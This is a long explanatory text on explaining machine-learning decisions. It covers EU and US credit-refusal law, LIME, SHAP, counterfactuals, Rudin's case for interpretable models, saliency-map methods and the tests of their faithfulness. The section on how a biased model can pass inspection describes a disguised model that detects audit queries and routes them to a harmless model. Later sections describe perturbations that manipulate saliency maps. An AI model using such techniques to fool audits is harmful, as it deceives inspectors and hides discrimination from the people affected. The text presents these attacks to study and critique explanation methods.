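Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so its practical effect beside the GDPR will probably be limited, according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Article 86 should still help someone whose loan officer considered the score along with other evidence, because the bank could deny that it drew strongly on the score.

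The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the Omnibus did not amend it. The Act's general start date, which *Article 113* still sets at 2 August 2026, therefore seems to apply. On a literal reading, people already have the right to an explanation, although most of the rules on high-risk systems have been postponed.

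A bank would have two reasonable objections. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Section 1, which has not started to apply. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps its 2025 credit model unchanged could claim that this exemption covers Article 86 as well. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which names credit assessment. Until a court decides, a refused applicant probably has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

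### What LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can provide

Counterfactuals fit the CJEU's suggestion closely. "With an income of £45,000 you would have scored 70" shows our applicant how a change in her data would have affected the result, and it is short enough to understand. But it mentions only income, and the Court also wants her to understand which of her personal data the bank used. The bank should therefore add that it considered her repayment record and the size of the loan. If her postcode also affected the score, omitting it would be a serious failure.

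A counterfactual fits Regulation B less well, because the regulation requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. Our applicant could have passed by earning more or by borrowing less, and finding the smallest change does not establish which factor was the principal reason.

SHAP produces a ranking, so it looks better suited to an American notice. But the bank has to choose the comparison carefully. The applicant's earlier SHAP values were both positive, so the bank can't cite either as a reason for refusing her. If the bank compares her with an applicant who only just passes, her income contributes minus ten, which it can report.

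The choice between interventional and conditional values also matters legally, because a bank that used conditional values might report a feature that its model ignores, which would not be a factor "actually considered or scored". Interventional values avoid this mistake. LIME is riskier, since its ranking of features may depend on the settings or the random sample.

None of these methods can fully answer a request under Article 86, because they analyse the model and the applicant is also entitled to know what part it played in the decision. One loan officer may approve everyone who scores above 70 without opening the file, while another may overrule the model every week. The bank has to find out from its staff and records how the model's score was used.

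The European and American duties both concern what the lender actually did, so they require faithful explanations. A plausible explanation that misdescribes the model would breach them, but the applicant would have little chance of noticing. CK had unusually good evidence that something was wrong, because the company's account of her credit standing contradicted the refusal. An explanation that agreed with the decision but gave a false reason for it would have been much harder to challenge.

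### How a biased model can pass inspection

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2020) showed that a company could produce such false reasons deliberately. LIME and Kernel SHAP feed a model altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's, so a company can train a classifier to recognise them.

The disguised model has three parts: a biased model, which the company uses for real decisions; a harmless model, which ignores race and gender; and the classifier, which sends realistic records to the biased model and artificial ones to the harmless model. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant from one ethnic group. When an inspector runs LIME on a refusal, the original application goes to the biased model, but nearly all of the altered copies go to the harmless one, which scores them on income. LIME fits its formula mainly to those copies, so it attributes the refusal to income.

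Slack and colleagues tried this on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants. They built models that decided entirely by race or, for the loans, by gender. Without the disguise, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature as the most important. With it, LIME usually ranked an innocuous feature first. The disguise worked less well against Kernel SHAP, which in some cases still ranked the sensitive feature among the most important.

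Some audits would still work despite this demonstration. The disguise leaves the real decisions unchanged, so an inspector who compared refusal rates for different ethnic groups would see the bias of these extreme models at once. Conditional SHAP values, which use realistic combinations, would be harder to detect and evade. Someone with access to the code could also find the three parts. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, which should include the code.

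An applicant has none of this access. The bank that refused her chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison, runs the calculation, and writes the letter. It has an interest in giving reasons that sound lawful and do not invite a complaint, and it may be able to do so without using a hidden model to deceive anyone. In the earlier example, the bank could truthfully give either income or loan size as the main reason by changing the comparison.

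### Rudin's case for using readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to use a black box for such decisions at all. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case could be used in its place, and that any other explanation is wrong about some cases. An explanatory model that agrees with a bank's network for 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell which group she belongs to.

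An inherently interpretable model removes this gap because the explanation is the calculation. An applicant who receives a table of points can add up her score and notice if a clerk entered the wrong income. Dun & Bradstreet's formula would have been too complicated for CK, but a short points table might well satisfy the CJEU's demand for a concise and intelligible account.

Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice, where some American courts use a proprietary risk score called COMPAS. On data from Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS at predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. The list predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. Treating young men differently from young women may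 well be objectionable, but a defendant's lawyer can at least see that the list does this and challenge it.

She also gives a general reason to expect such models to exist. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and in a large enough collection of good models, at least one is likely to be simple. This does not guarantee a simple model for every problem. Finding one can take considerable computing time and expert work, which a company has little incentive to pay for if it can sell a secret model. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well.

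### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

A readable model can reveal a misleading pattern in its training data. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

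An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care and the prediction that they would survive was usually correct. The prediction would have become dangerous only when a hospital used it to send such patients home. The most accurate model the researchers trained on these data was a neural network. They decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and might have learned others that nobody had spotted.

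In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data. Their model adds up separate risk contributions from each feature and from selected pairs of features, and a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. The asthma graph showed the false reduction in risk, and the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed similar patterns. Experts could correct a misleading graph by hand without retraining the model.

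LIME or SHAP might also have revealed the asthma effect if someone had applied them to the network's predictions for patients with asthma. But the additive model lets a doctor inspect every contribution, including those nobody had thought to question.

The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models can be less accurate, as in the original pneumonia project. The researchers measured how often a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. The neural network scored 0.86, while the logistic regression they preferred, a simple weighted sum of the features, scored 0.77. Rejecting the network avoided one danger, but with the simpler model a hospital would more often have rated a dying patient as safer than one who recovered.

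The later results suggest that this sacrifice was avoidable. Caruana and colleagues' additive model scored 0.858, slightly ahead of the 0.846 scored by a random forest, a black box made of many decision trees. The studies differ in their details, so the 0.858 is not closely comparable with the network's 0.86. Still, the additive model lost little or no predictive performance by being readable.

Rudin's argument is strongest for data like these, where each column, such as age or income, already means something to a person. The argument is harder to make for images, because a radiologist can't learn anything useful from a rule about the brightness of one pixel. Her group has built networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with training examples, but most computer vision researchers have kept conventional networks and tried to explain them afterwards.

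## How is a saliency map computed?

A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph enters a network as about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. LIME and SHAP would need the network to score a great many altered copies of it, unless the analyst first grouped the pixels into patches. Most saliency maps start from a quicker calculation, which requires access to the network's weights. Training already computes gradients by working backwards from the output, and the same backward pass can continue to the pixels.

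Researchers designed these methods mainly for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative numbers with zero. Many of these networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region.

### The plain gradient

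In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the pixels with the largest weights matter most. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks by treating the network as roughly linear in the neighbourhood of one picture, I₀. The gradient then takes the place of the weights:

w = ∂S_c / ∂I, evaluated at I₀

Here S_c is the network's score for class c, such as "dog". Each pixel has three gradients, one per colour, and its saliency is the largest of them, ignoring minus signs. A pixel is therefore bright on the map if a slight change to it would change the score a lot.

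A toy network takes two pixels as input, a = 1 and b = 2. One hidden unit computes 2a + b, which is 4, and another copies b, which is 2. The score is the first unit plus three times the second, or 10. The gradient is 2 for a and 4 for b, because b affects the score through both units.

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. With five guesses per picture, the method failed on 46.4% of the test pictures, against 29.9% for the winner. But their network had learned only from labels such as "dog", without being shown where the dog was, so the gradients carried some information about location. The maps tended to pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, so a separate program had to extend the bright area to nearby pixels of similar colour.

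### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

A month earlier, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had described a different way to map activations back to pixels, called deconvolution. It keeps one activation, sets the rest of its layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse. It returns each value to the position max-pooling took it from, removes negative values and applies flipped versions of the same filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this amounts to computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs.

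Let x be the input to a ReLU when the network processed the picture, and R the signal coming back from the layer above. The plain gradient passes R on only if x is positive. Deconvolution ignores x and passes R on only if R is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, passes R on only if both are positive.

| x | R | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
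|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max-pooling, so deconvolution had no record of where the largest activations had been and failed to produce recognisable images from the higher layers. Guided backpropagation instead gets its information about the picture from x, and it produced sharp images with or without max-pooling.

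Part of the sharpness comes from discarding negative signals, which belong to units that reduce the activation being explained. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient. A sharper picture may be easier to read, but its sharpness is not evidence that it represents the network more faithfully.

### Gradient times input and relevance propagation

A gradient shows how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which isn't the same as how much the pixel contributed. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, reported that saliency maps improve substantially if one multiplies each gradient by the value of the input:

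attributionᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying a pixel's gradient by its value estimates how much of the score would disappear if the pixel were set to zero. In the toy network, pixel a gets 1 × 2 = 2 and pixel b gets 2 × 4 = 8, which add up to the score of 10. But an input of zero always gets zero, so if zero stands for black, a black pixel gets no credit even when the network depends on its being black.

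Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, sets out from the start to divide up the score. It hands the score back one layer at a time and keeps the total the same in every layer. A common version of the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

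where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer below, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and zⱼ is the total that unit j received. The small number ε prevents division by something close to zero. Each unit returns its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed.

In the toy network, the first hidden unit supplied 4 of the 10 points and the second supplied 6. Pixels a and b each contributed 2 to the first unit, so they get 2 points each. The 6 points from the second unit all go to b, so the totals are again 2 for a and 8 for b.

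Shrikumar and colleagues proved that LRP and gradient times input give the same answer when ε shrinks to zero, provided that the network uses ReLUs or similar functions made of straight lines and zⱼ includes any constant that the unit adds to its total. Other versions of LRP can give different answers, so a reader of an LRP map needs to know which rules produced it. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020) applied the rule above, with ε = 1, to the last layer of networks that classified tissue images, and a different rule to the convolutional layers.

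### Grad-CAM

A map of individual pixels can be hard to read, and if a photograph contains both a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" should look different from the map for "cat". *Grad-CAM* (2016) addresses both problems by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps stand for larger and more meaningful patterns. It first calculates a weight for each feature map Aᵏ and then adds the maps together:

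αₖ = the average of ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ over all positions

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

Suppose one feature map responds to snouts and has a weight of 0.5 for "dog", while another responds to whiskers and has a weight of −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 5, the saliency map for "dog" has a value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1, which the ReLU changes to zero.

The resulting map is coarse. If the last layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in our photograph. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the coarse map by the guided backpropagation map, so it also lacks the negative signals that guided backpropagation discards.

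### When the gradient is zero

These methods depend on gradients at or near the actual input, which can be zero even when a feature made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has a single input, x, and its output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. When x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible because it is the only input. But the network is "saturated" at 2: the function is flat there, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Similarly, an image classifier's score for "fireboat" may be so high that slightly dimming the jets of water doesn't change it.

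Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a solution, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. For the network above, with 0 as the reference, it gives x the correct value of 1. They also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA. This is fairly persuasive evidence, because the researchers had designed the task and knew that both patterns mattered.

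However, DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair, with inputs x₁ and x₂. The first network subtracts 1 from x₁ before applying a ReLU and the second subtracts it afterwards, but a final ReLU makes their outputs identical. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1. With a reference of zero for both inputs, DeepLIFT assigns 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂ in the first network, and 1.5 and −0.5 in the second.

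Their own method, integrated gradients, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Its formula is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and x′ is the baseline, often a black image. The method gradually turns the baseline into the real input, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far the pixel's value moved. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the journey from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1.

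As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the whole difference in output, an axiom known here as completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The plain gradient breaks this rule in the saturated example by giving 0 when the difference is 1. A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a number of points, usually 20 to 300. Completeness also lets the analyst check this approximation. If the attributions don't add up to roughly the right total, the analyst should use more points.

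### The choice of baseline

Completeness does not determine which baseline to use. In the saturated example, x gets an attribution of 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1. All three attributions are complete, because each accounts for the full difference in output from its own baseline. An analyst using SHAP faces the same problem when choosing what to substitute for an absent feature.

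With images, the choice of baseline can leave an object out of the saliency map entirely. In a photograph of a pure black cat on pure white snow, a black baseline gives the cat zero attribution, because its pixels have the same value in the baseline and the photograph, which makes the first factor in the formula zero. A white baseline does the same to the snow.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's score is close to zero. A low score isn't enough, since someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that picture were the baseline, traces of the microscope might appear in the explanation of an elephant. A black image and an image of random noise meet both conditions equally well. They preferred black because it can show edges more cleanly, but this advantage in presentation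 doesn't make black the right comparison.

An analyst can also average the attributions over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baselines. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one baseline image, but the analyst still has to choose which images to include.

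The attribution also depends on the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose a network returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows a straight line, along which the first input is always smaller, so it gives that input all the credit. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring either answer seemed "somewhat subjective". They proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs cover only kinds of attribution chosen in advance.

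### SmoothGrad

Gradients can vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, which makes a map look speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the resulting maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it as

E_SG(x) = (1/N) · Σₙ E(x + gₙ)

where E is any explanation method, N is the number of copies, and each gₙ is noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

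Averaging can also include gradients from outside a flat region. In the saturated example with σ = 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.16. With σ = 0.5 it is about 0.02. Both figures are far below the actual rise of 1, and they differ only because the analyst chose different amounts of noise.

### What a correct map leaves out

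Even a saliency map that marks exactly the right pixels does not show how the network used them. For example, suppose one network multiplies two inputs and another averages them. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, each network returns 1, and integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each input. The attributions are the same even though setting one input to zero would reduce the first network's output to 0 and the second's to 0.5.

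Integrated gradients was designed to return the same attributions for two networks that always give the same output, even if they compute it differently. This is sensible for someone who wants to know which features to credit, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding out which computation a network performs.

Saliency maps of medical images have the same limit. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The map gave positive values to the edges of lesions and negative values to their interiors, so they concluded that the network focused on the boundaries. A specialist could compare this with her own judgement, but the map would not show her how the network recognised a boundary or combined several lesions into one grade. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address interactions between features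 or the network's "logic".

A map can still give researchers a reason to examine a network's architecture. In a chemistry network, the same team noticed that several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They found the cause in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### Text and transformers

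In text, tokens take the place of pixels. A language network turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an analyst can add up the attributions for those numbers to get one value per token. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. This embedding corresponds to no real word, but they argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

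They tried this on a network that predicted what kind of answer a question called for. The phrase "how many" pointed to a number, as one would expect, but the network also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a translation network, they made a separate map for each piece of the German output and found that "morgen" depended mostly on "morning". *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017) also applied LRP to text, marking words as evidence for or against a document's category.

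BERT and today's large language models are transformers, which use attention to mix information between tokens. The formulas for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients still work for transformers, because one can compute gradients through attention too. LRP needs additional rules, because its basic rule assumes fixed weights and the mixing weights in attention depend on the input. Grad-CAM needs a grid of positions, which a transformer for images can supply because it divides the picture into patches. When a model writes a long answer, the analyst must choose which token's score to explain, or produce a map for every token.

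In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list plain gradient maps, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients among the techniques widely used to explain and debug models at the level of pixels and tokens. Researchers have also applied the same calculations to activations inside a network. For safety work, Barez and colleagues recommend input attribution for debugging and for deciding what to investigate first, but consider it insufficient for explaining the internal computation.

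## Do saliency maps show what a network relies on?

Researchers cannot check a saliency map directly, because they don't already know which pixels a trained network relies on. They have instead tested saliency methods by making a change that should have a predictable effect on a faithful map and checking for that effect.

### Giving the network random weights

Suppose an analyst replaces all of a network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the saliency map again. Whatever the network had learned about dogs or tumours is gone, so if the map still looks the same, it can't have been showing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues built *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* around this randomised-model test. (Researchers have since made similar comparisons to check probes and sparse autoencoders, a tool used in AI safety research.)

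Their largest experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They randomised the output layer first and then worked down the network, one block of layers at a time, until no trained weights were left. In a second version, they randomised a single layer and kept the others as trained. They repeated both versions on small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

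They compared each new map with the original by eye and with four measures. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. One version kept the minus signs and the other dropped them, which can change the result. Suppose the trained network gives three pixels 9, −5 and 1, and the randomised network gives them −9, 5 and 1. The maps are identical without the signs, but the ranking is reversed with them. The other two measures treat the maps as pictures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the values in small windows, and the last compares the directions of edges.

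The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, since their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, because on Inception v3 its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the methods that failed. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights, so a doctor shown the second map would have had no reason to doubt it.

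Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. A person looking at the maps might not have noticed that the values had changed completely.

Multiplying by the input causes this. In a picture of a white 7 on a black background, the background gets zero whatever the network does, so the 7 shows up on the map. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients. The shape of the input still dominated the result.

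Guided backpropagation's maps resemble the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. To see how a saliency map might come to mark edges, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are switched on. In a patch of plain sky the ReLUs all behave alike, so the gradient is the same throughout. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, and the map shows a line. They suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks. People expect a good explanation to mark the outlines of objects, so it is easy to mistake an edge map for one.

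In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained networks until they got over 95% of the shuffled labels right. The networks could do this only by memorising, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but still gave positive values to most of the digit. In the integrated gradients maps, the signs of the values changed but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

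### Was the test fair?

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already replied to an earlier workshop version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They argued that two choices in the analysis made their method appear insensitive to parameter values.

Dropping the signs and counting the black pixels both inflated the rank correlation. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, and any network gives them zero when the baseline is black. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places. When they left out the black pixels, the unsigned correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at around 0.4, which is roughly the correlation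 produced by multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

The full version of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also reported signed correlations, which are consistent with Sundararajan and Taly's reply. The remaining disagreement is about whether the explanation is the numbers or the picture made from them. The numbers from integrated gradients do depend on the network, but Sundararajan and Taly accept that people mostly look at the picture. They say they have not shown that the method is trustworthy, only that the test did not show it to be untrustworthy.

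Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. The two networks' maps would then match even if the saliency method were perfect. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

They therefore designed tasks in which part of the image was irrelevant. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a chosen group of five classes. In the examples they show, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the relevant object,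 while the maps from random networks looked clearly different.

So guided backpropagation does not ignore the network altogether. This is a correction, and also good evidence for the method on these tasks, because the correct answer was known. It is less help to the doctor with the X-ray, who has a picture of one hand. The trained and untrained networks give the same map, so she can't tell from it which network she has. Yona and Greenfeld concluded, more pessimistically, that if both methods can pass the test, it is too weak to show which one to use.

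How well a saliency method performs also depends on the network's design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested two methods, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed when they randomized the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on a detector called EfficientDet-D0 and only 1 on an older one, Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on that network. The scores are partly subjective and come from only 15 images, but they are a good reason to test each method on the network it will be used to explain.

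Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made the most technical objections. One concerns the similarity measure. For two matching patches of the maps, A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's average value, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the second factor very small. The test treats a low SSIM as a success, so a "saliency method" that ignored the network and returned random speckles would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves rather like noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

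The other objection is that the test randomises layers from the top down, which leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues also proved that strong activations in the trained layers are likely to keep dominating the output when the weights above them are random.

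Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. Suppose a skip connection carries 9 points of a score of 10 and the layer itself contributes 1. Randomising the layer might turn that 1 into −0.5, lowering the score to 8.5. Most of the calculation is unchanged, so a faithful map should be mostly unchanged too. Binder and colleagues found this pattern in the network ResNet-34, where randomising one layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals.

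They also replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. By this standard, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the one from randomising the weights. They concluded that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but that the amount of change shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

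I think the original finding survives most of this, though in a narrower form.

The arguments about order and skip connections apply while part of the network is still trained, but guided backpropagation's maps looked the same even when no trained part remained. Noise can't explain why guided backpropagation failed the test, though it can explain why a bad method passes.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the test, meant to repair it. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, so that a method gains less from producing speckled maps. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, as Binder and colleagues would predict, but the overall comparison changed little. On one network, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

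The second version avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and calculates

score = [ξ(random) − ξ(trained)] / ξ(trained)

where ξ is the entropy of the map's values, a measure of how evenly they spread over a set of bins. If the trained network's map has its values split equally between two bins, ξ is log 2. If the random network's map spreads them equally over four, ξ is log 4, which is twice as much, and the score is 1. A positive score means that the map became less orderly when the network lost its training. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and data, and none was consistently the best. They judged that all ten fell short in absolute terms.

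### The same answer with a different map

A faithful map should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this by changing the pixel values used to represent images. One network received MNIST images with black as 0 and white as 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, making black −1 and white 0, and adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the difference. The two networks have the same weights and always produce the same output for the same picture.

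The toy network from the discussion of gradients shows what can go wrong. Its inputs were a = 1 and b = 2, its hidden units computed 2a + b and b, and its score was the first unit plus three times the second, or 10. If we subtract 1 from both inputs, we can compensate by adding 3 to the first unit and 1 to the second. The score is still 10 and the gradients are still 2 and 4, but gradient times input changes from 2 and 8 to 0 and 4.

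Kindermans and colleagues found the same failure on the digits for gradient times input and for a version of LRP. Integrated gradients failed when the baseline was all zeros but passed when it was a black image, because the value for black shifted with the data. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation also passed. But guided backpropagation does badly on the test with random weights, so passing only one of the two tests is not enough.

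They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of subtracting the same number everywhere, and again adjusted the network to cancel the change. The pattern appeared in the maps from integrated gradients with every baseline they tried, although it had no effect on any prediction. An analyst who knew about the pattern could restore the original map by adding the pattern to the baseline as well. Someone who received the network and its data without knowing how the images were prepared could be misled.

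Other researchers left the network alone and altered the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for a change δ that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with no pixel changed by more than ε and the predicted label unchanged

Here I is the saliency map and D measures the difference between two maps. In one version, D grows as the pixels that were originally most important become less so. In another, it grows as the centre of the highlighted area moves. In a third, it grows as the highlights move into a region the attacker chose. The search takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases D.

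Ghorbani and colleagues ran these attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, with maps made by the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. For all three methods, changes that a person could not see produced very different maps. The researchers worry about a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the network classifies two identical-looking scans as malignant, their maps could still lead the doctor to biopsy different places.

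Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. Their search minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, h is the saliency map, hᵗ is the map the attacker wants and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map became that of a cat, and another so that its map spelled out a message that the explanation had been manipulated. They tested six methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP, on 100 images each. The maps came close to their targets, no classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by only about a thousandth.

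In this attack, the attacker only has to supply the picture, although the search for it uses the network's weights. Fooling LIME and SHAP with a disguised model required control of the model itself.

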